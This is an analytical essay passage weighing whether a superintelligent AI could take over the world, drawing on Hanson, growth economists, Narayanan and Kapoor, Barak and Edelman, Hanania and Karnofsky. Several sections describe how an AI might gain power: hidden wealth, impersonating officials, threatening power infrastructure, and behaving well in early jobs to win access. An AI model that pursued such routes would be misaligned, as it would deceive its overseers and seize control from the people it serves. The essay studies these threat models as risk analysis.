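Hanson published "I Still Don't Get Foom" on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2014, soon after reading *Superintelligence*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion inside a single project. Hanson expects machines to eventually become better than people at almost every mental task, and he thinks this could make the world economy grow much faster. But he can't accept that a machine that usually loses to one ordinary person could take over the world a few weeks later, when the team behind it has only a tiny share of the world's resources.

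Hanson says the world economy doubles about every fifteen years. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources would have to double them nearly 17 times to match the rest of the world. If it doubled them every year, it would need about 18 years, since the rest of the world would be growing too. To catch up in eight weeks, it would have to double them every three or four days.

Hanson thinks minds and computers both work by combining modules that each do a narrow job well, and that a system good at many tasks probably needs thousands of them. Most software progress comes from getting details right, adapting old modules to new settings, or waiting until hardware is cheap enough to use an existing idea. Those who make an improvement usually sell it, which pays for the next one and lets others build on it. A secretive project would keep its gains from its rivals but have no customers.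 If better software makes it easier to write still better software, the rivals benefit almost as much as the project does.

He compares Bostrom's picture to what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined on hearing that a mighty thing called industry, made with coal and iron, was coming. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and threatening the town with it. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions, and it takes thousands of people in thousands of places to run it.

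An earlier post, *The Betterness Explosion* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), makes the point with a joke about a man who discovers the theory of how to be better. He uses it to improve his health, his jokes, his business and the theory itself, until he is good enough at everything to conquer the world. Hanson says this sounds silly because "betterness" is mostly a word for what we want, and we have no reason to expect a powerful theory of it. He thinks people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in much the same way, treating a label for many skills as if it named a single skill.

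Later developments have weakened this part of Hanson's case. He allows that if one thing is holding back many abilities, removing it can improve them all at once, as when a drug that clouds someone's thinking wears off. Language models fit this exception better than he expected, since larger ones improved at many subjects at once. Hanson wrote in 2014 that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference, but the transformer, a network design from 2017, did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong.

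His argument about rivals has held up better. A method for improving many skills at once gives no company a lead if its rivals have it too, and several companies have used similar methods to build comparable models. They also sell access to those models, much as he said innovators do.

Hanson complains that Bostrom says little in reply. Bostrom lists the advantages of digital minds over brains, but all software has those advantages. Bostrom's best answer is probably his example of a project that starts with a six-month lead and widens its lead over its rivals. Yudkowsky had given a different answer in a 2008 debate with Hanson that later became a book. They argued over UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are so good at improving one another that it plans to keep them to itself until it can take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had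 even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that AI belongs with the few developments that changed the pace of everything after them, such as brains, farming and industry, and is not just another set of tools.

History partly supports Yudkowsky. Britain industrialized first and came to rule about a quarter of the world's people, but that took more than a century, and Britain was already a great power when it began. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky says the key issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a mind can do after using its thinking to improve computers and minds. A high return would explain how an AI could improve quickly, but not why only one project had such an AI.

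Even excellent ideas can take decades to spread when other people have to act on them. A commenter on Hanson's 2014 post suggested that a machine needn't build more than everyone else if it can ask better questions. Ignaz Semmelweis saved patients by realizing that doctors should wash their hands, and Malcom McLean reorganized world trade by treating the box, rather than the goods inside it, as the thing to ship. The commenter thinks such a change could happen in weeks, but most doctors rejected Semmelweis's advice during his lifetime, and rebuilding ports around containers took decades.

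### What a thousandfold gain in thinking is worth

While Hanson asks who would benefit from cheap thinking, other economists ask how large the benefits would be even if everyone shared them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) build on William Baumol's observation from the 1960s that industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap and people want only so much of them. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Growth may therefore depend less on what we are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Workers eventually have almost nothing left to do, yet labor still earns about two-thirds of all income, because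 the few remaining tasks are indispensable and expensive.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that output, *Y*, depends on a cognitive input, *C*, and a physical input, *P*, which stands for things like factories, land and energy:

*Y* = (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*P*)^(−1)

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. If *C* rises to 1,000, the first fraction shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0005, but the second stays at 0.5. Output is then 1 ÷ 0.5005, or just under 2. Raising *C* to a billion would bring output closer to 2 but never past it, because the physical input is now the bottleneck. Doubling *P* as well would bring output to almost 4.

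This result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. If the elasticity is 1, output is the square root of *C* × *P*, and the same thousandfold gain raises it to about 32. Other values give very different answers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a thousandfold rise in *C* | Limit on output, however large *C* becomes |
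| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 266 | None |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it would reassure almost no one. A critic therefore has to show that the elasticity is well below 1.

The example also bears on Bostrom's economic productivity superpower. If the elasticity is 0.5 and markets are competitive, a thousandfold rise in *C* cuts the share of income that goes to thinking from 50 percent to 0.1 percent. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of the physical input. An AI that could sell only its thinking would get a far lower price for it, unless it was the only seller.

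Charles Jones calls bottlenecks of this kind weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what the computer should work on. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his version after the rubber O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Their failure in 1986 was enough to kill the crew, however well the shuttle's other parts worked.

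Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy and the elasticity is *σ*, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software would add only about 2 percent to output. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does everything a person could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity at this work would raise output by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

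Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases its title's conclusion partly on calculations like these. But the calculation leaves the remaining tasks unchanged. A limitless supply of engineers would presumably find better ways to mine ore and put up buildings, even if, as Kelly says, they had to wait for experiments.

### How easily thinking replaces other inputs

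Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 mainly on studies of how readily businesses replace workers with equipment. The preferred estimate in one analysis of many earlier studies is 0.3, and some newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity they need, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They also look at payments for computing as a share of income, which peaked at around 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent, although computers have become vastly more powerful. If computing could easily substitute for everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

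William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, draws a different conclusion from the evidence about elasticity, the number that matters most. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he puts the elasticity between capital and labor close to 1 and says the data "speak softly if at all" on which side of 1 it falls. For information technology and other inputs, he finds a value above 1, although it may have dropped below 1 for equipment since 2000.

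Both reviews also rely on evidence from machines that needed people to operate them. Nordhaus recognizes that this might mislead us, because each pilot's productivity doubles if an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite if it needs none. An elasticity measured while every aircraft had a pilot may be of little use for predicting the effects of drones.

Nordhaus did not rest his case on the elasticity alone. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year and looked for signs of one in American data. In his model, technology improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25, and growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. He reasoned that an economy on such a path should show several symptoms, and he ran six tests:

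- The elasticity between capital and labor should be above 1. He called the evidence ambiguous.
- Productivity growth should be rising. It peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970.
- Owners of capital should be getting a growing share of income. They are, but at the recent rate their share will not reach 80 percent, where growth takes off in the model, until about 2100.
- Capital should be growing faster than output. Overall it was not.
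- Information technology should make up a growing share of all capital. It does, but it would take more than a century to dominate.
- If official statistics were missing a boom in computing, other industries should show unexplained gains. They did not.

Hanson later wrote in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the best estimates reject four of the six predictions. This is slightly too strong, because Nordhaus called one of the four ambiguous.

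The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way when the data ended, around 2015, but weaker evidence about later years. Nordhaus projects past trends forward, and trends that predate modern language models can't show whether those models will change them.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In a more realistic model, thinking also improves the physical side of the economy, because researchers invent better machines. How much this helps depends on how hard the next invention is. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the source of Thorstad's figure for the decline in semiconductor research productivity. It also found that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

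Jones and Tonetti build this finding into their forecast. In their model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to:

*R* ÷ *Q*³

Once the stock of existing ideas (*Q*) has doubled, it takes eight times as much research effort (*R*) to keep ideas growing at the same rate. A fixed team of researchers, however clever, would soon be unable to keep up that rate. But research effort can grow. New ideas let machines take over more tasks, which raises output, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel.

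How much growth accelerates depends on how quickly machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If instead the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so the model is no longer realistic at that point, but growth in the years before would still be extraordinary.

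The slower forecast is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate a single number for the strength of the feedback, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. They get 2.06 for the economy that behaves like the computer industry and 0.95 for the one that continues past patterns. If AI made it easier to build on earlier ideas, so that the formula divided by *Q*² instead of *Q*³, the 0.95 would become about 1.4.

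Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests that AI may have an effect of this kind because it helps scientists find and combine earlier work. He also objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, when companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. He admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

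The historical numbers are shaky too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Based on its answers, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across American business. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report this themselves, in a draft they label preliminary, but it is a good reason not to take their dates too seriously.

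### If machines can do the physical work as well

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make the best-known case for much faster growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They treat AI as a workforce. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much, and they also have more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. Growth doesn't keep accelerating this way in a human economy because people don't have twice as many children when their income doubles. But a company that employs AI workers can spend its profits on more of them, so each round of growth pays for a larger workforce, which makes the next round faster.

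Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that growth could plausibly become about ten times as fast as now if AI can broadly replace human labor, but say nobody should be highly confident of this.

In the worked example, the optimists expect *P* to rise along with *C*. If both rise a thousandfold, so does output, whatever the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines can do everything, but disagree with the optimists about how long the last tasks will keep needing people. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people and the elasticity were 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95 percent would raise output less than fourfold. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused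 night. Brooks's record of slow progress with household robots suggests that tasks like these are hard to automate.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. That disagreement depends on how soon somebody builds machines that can do the rewiring, so a better theory of elasticities won't settle it.

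### What economists have forecast

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, made the most widely quoted cautious forecast. He estimated that over the next ten years AI would affect tasks making up about 4.6 percent of the American economy and would cut their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66 percent, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

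Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until 2034, so it is too early to say who was closer. His estimate of what AI could do is already out of date. By March 2026, Coey thought AI was becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering, which goes well beyond a modest saving on a few tasks. But effects on the wider economy have been slower to appear. Storm, a fierce critic of the AI industry, cites a 2026 survey of 6,000 businesses in four countries, in which about 80 percent said AI had had no measurable effect on their employment or productivity over the past three years.

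That survey is weaker evidence for Acemoglu than it seems, because most of those three years came before AI could do long tasks without help. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* says that earlier technological revolutions showed up in economic data only years or decades later, after businesses had reorganized around them. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* notes that most estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy still come from models rather than measured output.

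The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030, but expected economic growth and employment to stay close to their historical trends. They gave extremely rapid progress in AI a 14 percent chance. The survey also covered AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The typical forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, slightly above official projections.

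The survey also asked economists to assume that AI would surpass humans at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they then predicted growth of 3.5 percent in 2050, about 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth of Americans holding 80 percent of all wealth, the highest share since 1939. Even in this scenario, they expected the distribution of wealth to change more than the rate of economic growth.

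These economists either believe bottlenecks will be very hard to remove or find it hard to imagine a world unlike the one in their data. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* were more open to a surprising outcome. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, rich countries would be growing by at least 10 percent a year in 2050.

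### Control without growth

All these forecasts are about output, but people can gain control without producing more. Hanson connects the two when he says that if a project can't innovate faster than the world, it can't outgrow the world and so take it over. But the Bolsheviks seized the Russian state in 1917, when its economy was collapsing. In the 13th century the Mongols conquered China, which was far richer than Mongolia. Officers who stage a successful coup get an army, a treasury and a tax system that other people built. Growth models leave out such events because they assume that anyone who wants an input pays for it.

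The outcome of a conflict depends on the relative strength of the two sides. A thousandfold gain in thinking only doubles output when the elasticity is 0.5, but a country that doubled its output would have a large advantage in a war against an evenly matched rival whose output had not grown. Nordhaus notes that military technology tends to be winner-take-all, which gives governments a powerful reason to automate it. He adds that innovators, from the makers of bows and arrows to the makers of nuclear weapons, have always eventually lost their lead because secrets spread. A temporary lead could still last long enough to win, although the United States did not take over the world in the four years after 1945 when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

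Economic statistics also weight tasks by how much people pay for them, and an AI seeking control might not need most of those tasks done. Jones and Tonetti's list of work that machines may not do for decades includes running a kindergarten class and playing professional sports, neither of which an AI would need to take control. But it would still need somebody to repair power stations and chip factories, which is similar to the rewiring that Jones, Tonetti and Brooks all expect to remain difficult.

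Jones himself warns that weak links could make AI more dangerous even while they slow its benefits, since breaking one link can do enormous damage. He gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the worked example, a thousandfold increase in thinking doubles output, while cutting the physical input to a tenth destroys more than 80 percent of it. Anyone who could credibly threaten to make such a cut might be able to demand a lot without producing anything. But an AI runs on the same power grid as everyone else, so it would have to choose its threats carefully.

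Jones does not think slow growth is a reason to relax. In slides for a February 2026 talk, he values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of national output every year on avoiding it. He says spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of American output, is easy to justify.

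## The view that power comes from resources and institutions

Some critics accept that AI may become far more capable than people, but say it would still lack offices, property and trust, which people can refuse to give it. Rulers get much of what they need by giving orders, which soldiers, tax collectors and judges obey because of the office the ruler holds. An AI in the economists' models instead gets what it needs by producing and trading.

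In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, he suspects that it correlates with extreme power even less than height does. In his view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority.

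Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's talents, but he says that training AI for jobs such as coding does little to give it those talents. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce. This is only mildly reassuring, because those companies would then own a great deal. One reader replied that a great physicist may be an idiot about social matters, but a single AI could have both scientific and social skills.

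In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski similarly pointed out that Stephen Hawking, one of the most brilliant people then alive, couldn't have made his cat get into its carrier if it didn't want to. But Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, which is how powerful people get most things done. So although the example shows that a thinker needs helpers, it leaves open how hard they are to find.

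### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on the distinction between capability and power. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is roughly how well a system can perform tasks, with power, which is the ability to modify one's environment.

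People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this power to our tools and knowledge, and say it makes us "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

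Chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on the moves it recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since roughly matched professional forecasters, but the prediction would be wrong only if AI clearly outperformed them.

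Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: growing capability gives an AI power, and that power leads to a loss of control. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI's goals will match ours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they want to stop the AI from getting the power. They would borrow methods from other kinds of engineering. For example, the rule of "least privilege" limits a program to the data and equipment its task requires, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a preset limit. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because either that person would start approving decisions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

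These critics also expect people to test an AI in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they considered putting it in charge of anything important.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that this filter can fail. A program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests, partly because the test data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. When hospitals started using the program, it missed two-thirds of cases. That error was unintentional, but an AI that wanted more access would have strong reason to behave well in its early jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", and point out that developers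 can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They may be right, but their case then depends on developers' ability to detect deception as well as on institutions.

They argue that recklessness is bad for business too. Among four companies working on self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media went differently. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. It is easier to blame a carmaker for a crash than to trace the harm done by a news feed, and harm from an AI that gradually gained influence over a company or a ministry would also be hard to trace.

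The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate, deeper analysis. This is a large omission in an argument about control, because armed forces can seize what others refuse to hand over. A general who fears that enemy weapons will react faster also has a strong reason to let machines make decisions.

### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

AI 2027 appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and many readers treated the two as rivals. Scott Alexander replied at length on behalf of AI 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say Alexander mostly talks past them, and that a middle position between the two views would probably be inconsistent. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely rather than slightly wrong.

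Alexander thinks a great deal depends on whether AI can improve itself, and he was surprised that they hardly mentioned the subject. They answer that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better program still has to wait for a company to reorganize or a legislature to change the law. But in a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. The concession fits badly with their main argument, because self-improvement shouldn't make much difference if the limits really are external.

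The other dispute is about forecasting. Alexander argues that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasting, so it would be odd if humans had reached the maximum possible skill. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim was about trained teams with good data and software, not the unaided brain. They think such teams can already forecast almost as accurately as is possible.

This answers Alexander's point about evolution, but it leaves open how long the people on such a team will contribute anything. Teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since programs improved sharply in the late 2010s, presumably because the human partner no longer helped.

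AI 2027 asks what the world will look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think so much depends on what people choose to do. They accept that human choices could produce something like AI 2027, and call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Their claim that people decide how much power AI gets is therefore partly advice, which people may not follow. They returned to this problem in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They recommend making society more resilient through ordinary policy rather than extraordinary government powers, but they also discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

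The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Kapoor has debated Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and in September 2025 the two sides were drafting a joint statement of the points they shared. *AI is not normal technology*, a later critique, also accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much it could change what it means to be human.

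### Long plans in an unpredictable world

An AI that got past all these controls would still need a way to take power. Boaz Barak, who had criticized Chollet's essay in 2017, wrote *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* in 2022 with Ben Edelman, another computer scientist. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields and that some systems will pursue goals over years. But they deny that such a system would easily beat humans, because the people it faced would have AI too.

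Barak and Edelman distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it is finished, but they can't be confident about a ten-year strategy for a company or country until it has been tried. Barak and Edelman imagine one firm with AI engineers, AI advisers and a human chief executive, and another run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage, because the distant future is too unpredictable for a cleverer executive to see much further into it.

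Weather forecasting shows why. Suppose that any error in today's temperature reading doubles with each day of the forecast. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees will be wrong by 0.8 degrees after three days and by 6.4 degrees after six. If simply quoting the average for the time of year is also wrong by about 6.4 degrees, the forecast is worthless from the sixth day on. In general:

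Days of useful forecast = log₂(6.4 ÷ initial error)

A second forecaster whose initial error is a thousand times smaller gets 16 useful days, and a third whose error is a thousand times smaller again gets 26. Each thousandfold gain in precision adds only ten days, and for the weather six months from now, none of the three can do much better than the average for that time of year.

This is a good argument against a secret master plan that has to work move by move for years, but a weaker one against an AI that takes opportunities as they arise. The second forecaster can make a new forecast every morning, and so will always see 16 days ahead while the first sees only six. In a long contest, that advantage could help every day. People also drive from Los Angeles to New York without predicting the traffic in Ohio, by heading roughly northeast and avoiding whatever is in front of them.

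Barak and Edelman apply their distinction to Bostrom's superpowers. They say hacking, technology research and economic productivity are work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run companies or countries. But an engineer who could empty any bank account unnoticed would have power without holding such a position. They suspect that intelligence amplification may depend mostly on getting more computing power. On social manipulation, they say a large advantage in intelligence can be of little help, as anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows. But dog owners can get the bone back, often by offering something better, so the example may show only that offering a trade works better than arguing.

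Barak and Edelman support their view of leadership with scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, which puts them roughly in the top fifth of the population. Doctors scored higher, at 1.2, but earned only a third as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, top executives would come from the top tenth of a percent. But in the same table, executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest group, so intelligence may still help with larger organizations. All these people also fall within the normal human range, and Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies here too, that we can learn little about a much larger difference from small differences between people.

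Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers can easily train AI to pursue long-term goals. An AI that learns by trial and error needs to succeed occasionally to find out what works. If every step carries a 10 percent chance of a dead end, about a third of ten-step attempts will succeed, compared with only one in 38,000 attempts with a hundred steps. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a political campaign.

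AI has improved at long tasks since Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, and agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. But its successes in programming and mathematics mostly count as short-term under their distinction between short-term and long-term tasks, because a computer can run a program or check a proof as soon as it is complete. A reader of the essay objected that the distinction was never that clear. Richard Hamilton had worked out a research program for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone could tell whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. If AI gets better at research programs of this kind, some of the skill may carry over to strategy.

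### Problems too hard for any mind

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, published in early 2023, the political writer Richard Hanania argued that the return on intelligence falls off sharply in most of life. He called himself a complete novice on AI and asked readers to tell him where he was wrong. He says extra intelligence can be useless because a problem is either too easy or too hard. Once you understand that five times five is 25, being cleverer doesn't help you understand it better. On a hard problem, such as bringing democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 120 will have more sensible ideas than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He also thinks no amount of intelligence, at least on the scales we know, would persuade Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and aspire to play professional football.

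Hanania considers a takeover too hard a problem for an AI. An AI can't practice for world politics as it can for chess, because it would have to test any model against a reality it doesn't yet control. Social systems also get complicated quickly as they grow. Three people at a party form three pairs, but six form 15.

He also considers an opportunistic AI that has no grand plan but outwits whoever is in its way. He answers that its opponents would get tougher at every stage. Fooling a few engineers doesn't mean it could take over a state, and the longer the takeover took, the more time people would have to respond or to build other AIs to oppose it.

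In a follow-up post, Hanania published replies from readers, many of whom had pointed out that killing people, or threatening to, is much easier than governing them. A president can order a nuclear strike without understanding the society it destroys. Hanania conceded that his argument from complexity now seemed wrong. A machine that killed everyone would still lose the people who keep its power on, but it could avoid that problem by threatening people instead, if they believed the threat.

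Other readers stressed speed, as MIRI had in its reply to Davis. Hanania didn't know what to make of this, so he quoted Pinker's side of a debate with Aaronson about a sped-up Einstein. Pinker argued that thinking faster would only have led Einstein and Bertrand Russell to give the same bad advice on world affairs sooner. Einstein recommended creating a world government, and Russell wanted the United States to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless it submitted to one.

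Pinker also argues that searching a thousand times faster hardly helps, because the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If a theory is a series of yes-or-no choices, a scientist searching a thousand times faster can cover theories with only ten more choices in the same time, because ten choices have 1,024 combinations. This is a sound objection to blind search. But Pinker himself says that scientists make progress by searching only where true theories are likely to be, and an AI might be better than people at choosing where to search.

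Hanania and Pinker continued the discussion by email. Hanania suggested that arguments about IQ had led people to imagine intelligence as a single scale running from animals through humans to machines. In another email, which Marginal Revolution reproduced, Pinker complained that predictions of doom ignore the "messy and unanticipatable nuisances of the human and physical world". Hanania came to regard Pinker's position as a better version of his own. He thought it didn't rule out a superintelligence that could destroy humanity, but might mean there was more time to prepare.

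### How an AI might come by authority

If power comes from resources and institutions, an AI could try to get them. One of Hanania's readers gave the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who became a billionaire without anyone seeing him in person. An AI with that much money could hire people over the internet to do any physical work it needed. Hanania had said that an AI that merely behaved like a capricious billionaire wouldn't be very frightening, but he found this a convincing picture of how money could lead to something worse. But a fortune depends on banks and courts that recognize its owner. Once a government found out that the owner was a runaway AI, it could freeze the accounts, so the AI would have to conceal itself or use money that no bank controls.

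An AI could also use authority that belongs to someone else. In February 2016, thieves who had hacked Bangladesh's central bank sent payment orders in its name for nearly a billion dollars. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York paid $101 million of this and held back the rest. Institutions act on instructions that appear to come from the right person, so someone can use powers the public never gave them by deceiving, bribing or impersonating a few officials. But checks stopped most of the theft, and an attempt to take over a whole government would face many more.

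People may simply give AI authority because it does good work. Another of Hanania's readers expects competition to make AI indispensable to industry and finance before it is especially intelligent. Any later superintelligence would then already have connections to "every important lever of power". The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related argument in *Control Inversion*. He expects AI to absorb more and more power as it becomes more autonomous, whereas a tool gives power to whoever holds it.

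Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would blindly trust an AI chief executive, since boards can't even agree on how well human ones are doing. But they find it plausible that leaders will use AI advisers. A board whose adviser had been right for ten years might stop checking the advice. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions made by an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. The post questions what people will contribute after that, and whether "normal" is still the right word.

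Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Market pressure should discourage companies from using systems that fail visibly. But if a system seldom fails, competition would encourage companies to give it more authority.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize writers who imagine that AI will dissolve human institutions like an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent. An AI that wanted control would have good reason to keep those institutions, because it would need their staff to carry out its orders.

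## Defenders' restatement: many fast copies instead of one genius

Most of the critics so far have imagined a single brilliant machine and asked where it would get equipment, money and helpers. Many defenders now start from a large number of less brilliant machines. Patel, who doubts that great intelligence usually brings an individual great power, explains why numbers might matter more. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having lots of people like him helped Britain build a global empire. A company with a program that had his abilities could run as many copies as its computers allowed, without having to find and hire more people like him.

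### Three hundred million remote workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without any of Bostrom's superpowers. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. The AIs he describes can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, but no more. Like Bostrom, he leaves the question of motive for another time, and he asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" the AIs work together to overthrow humanity.

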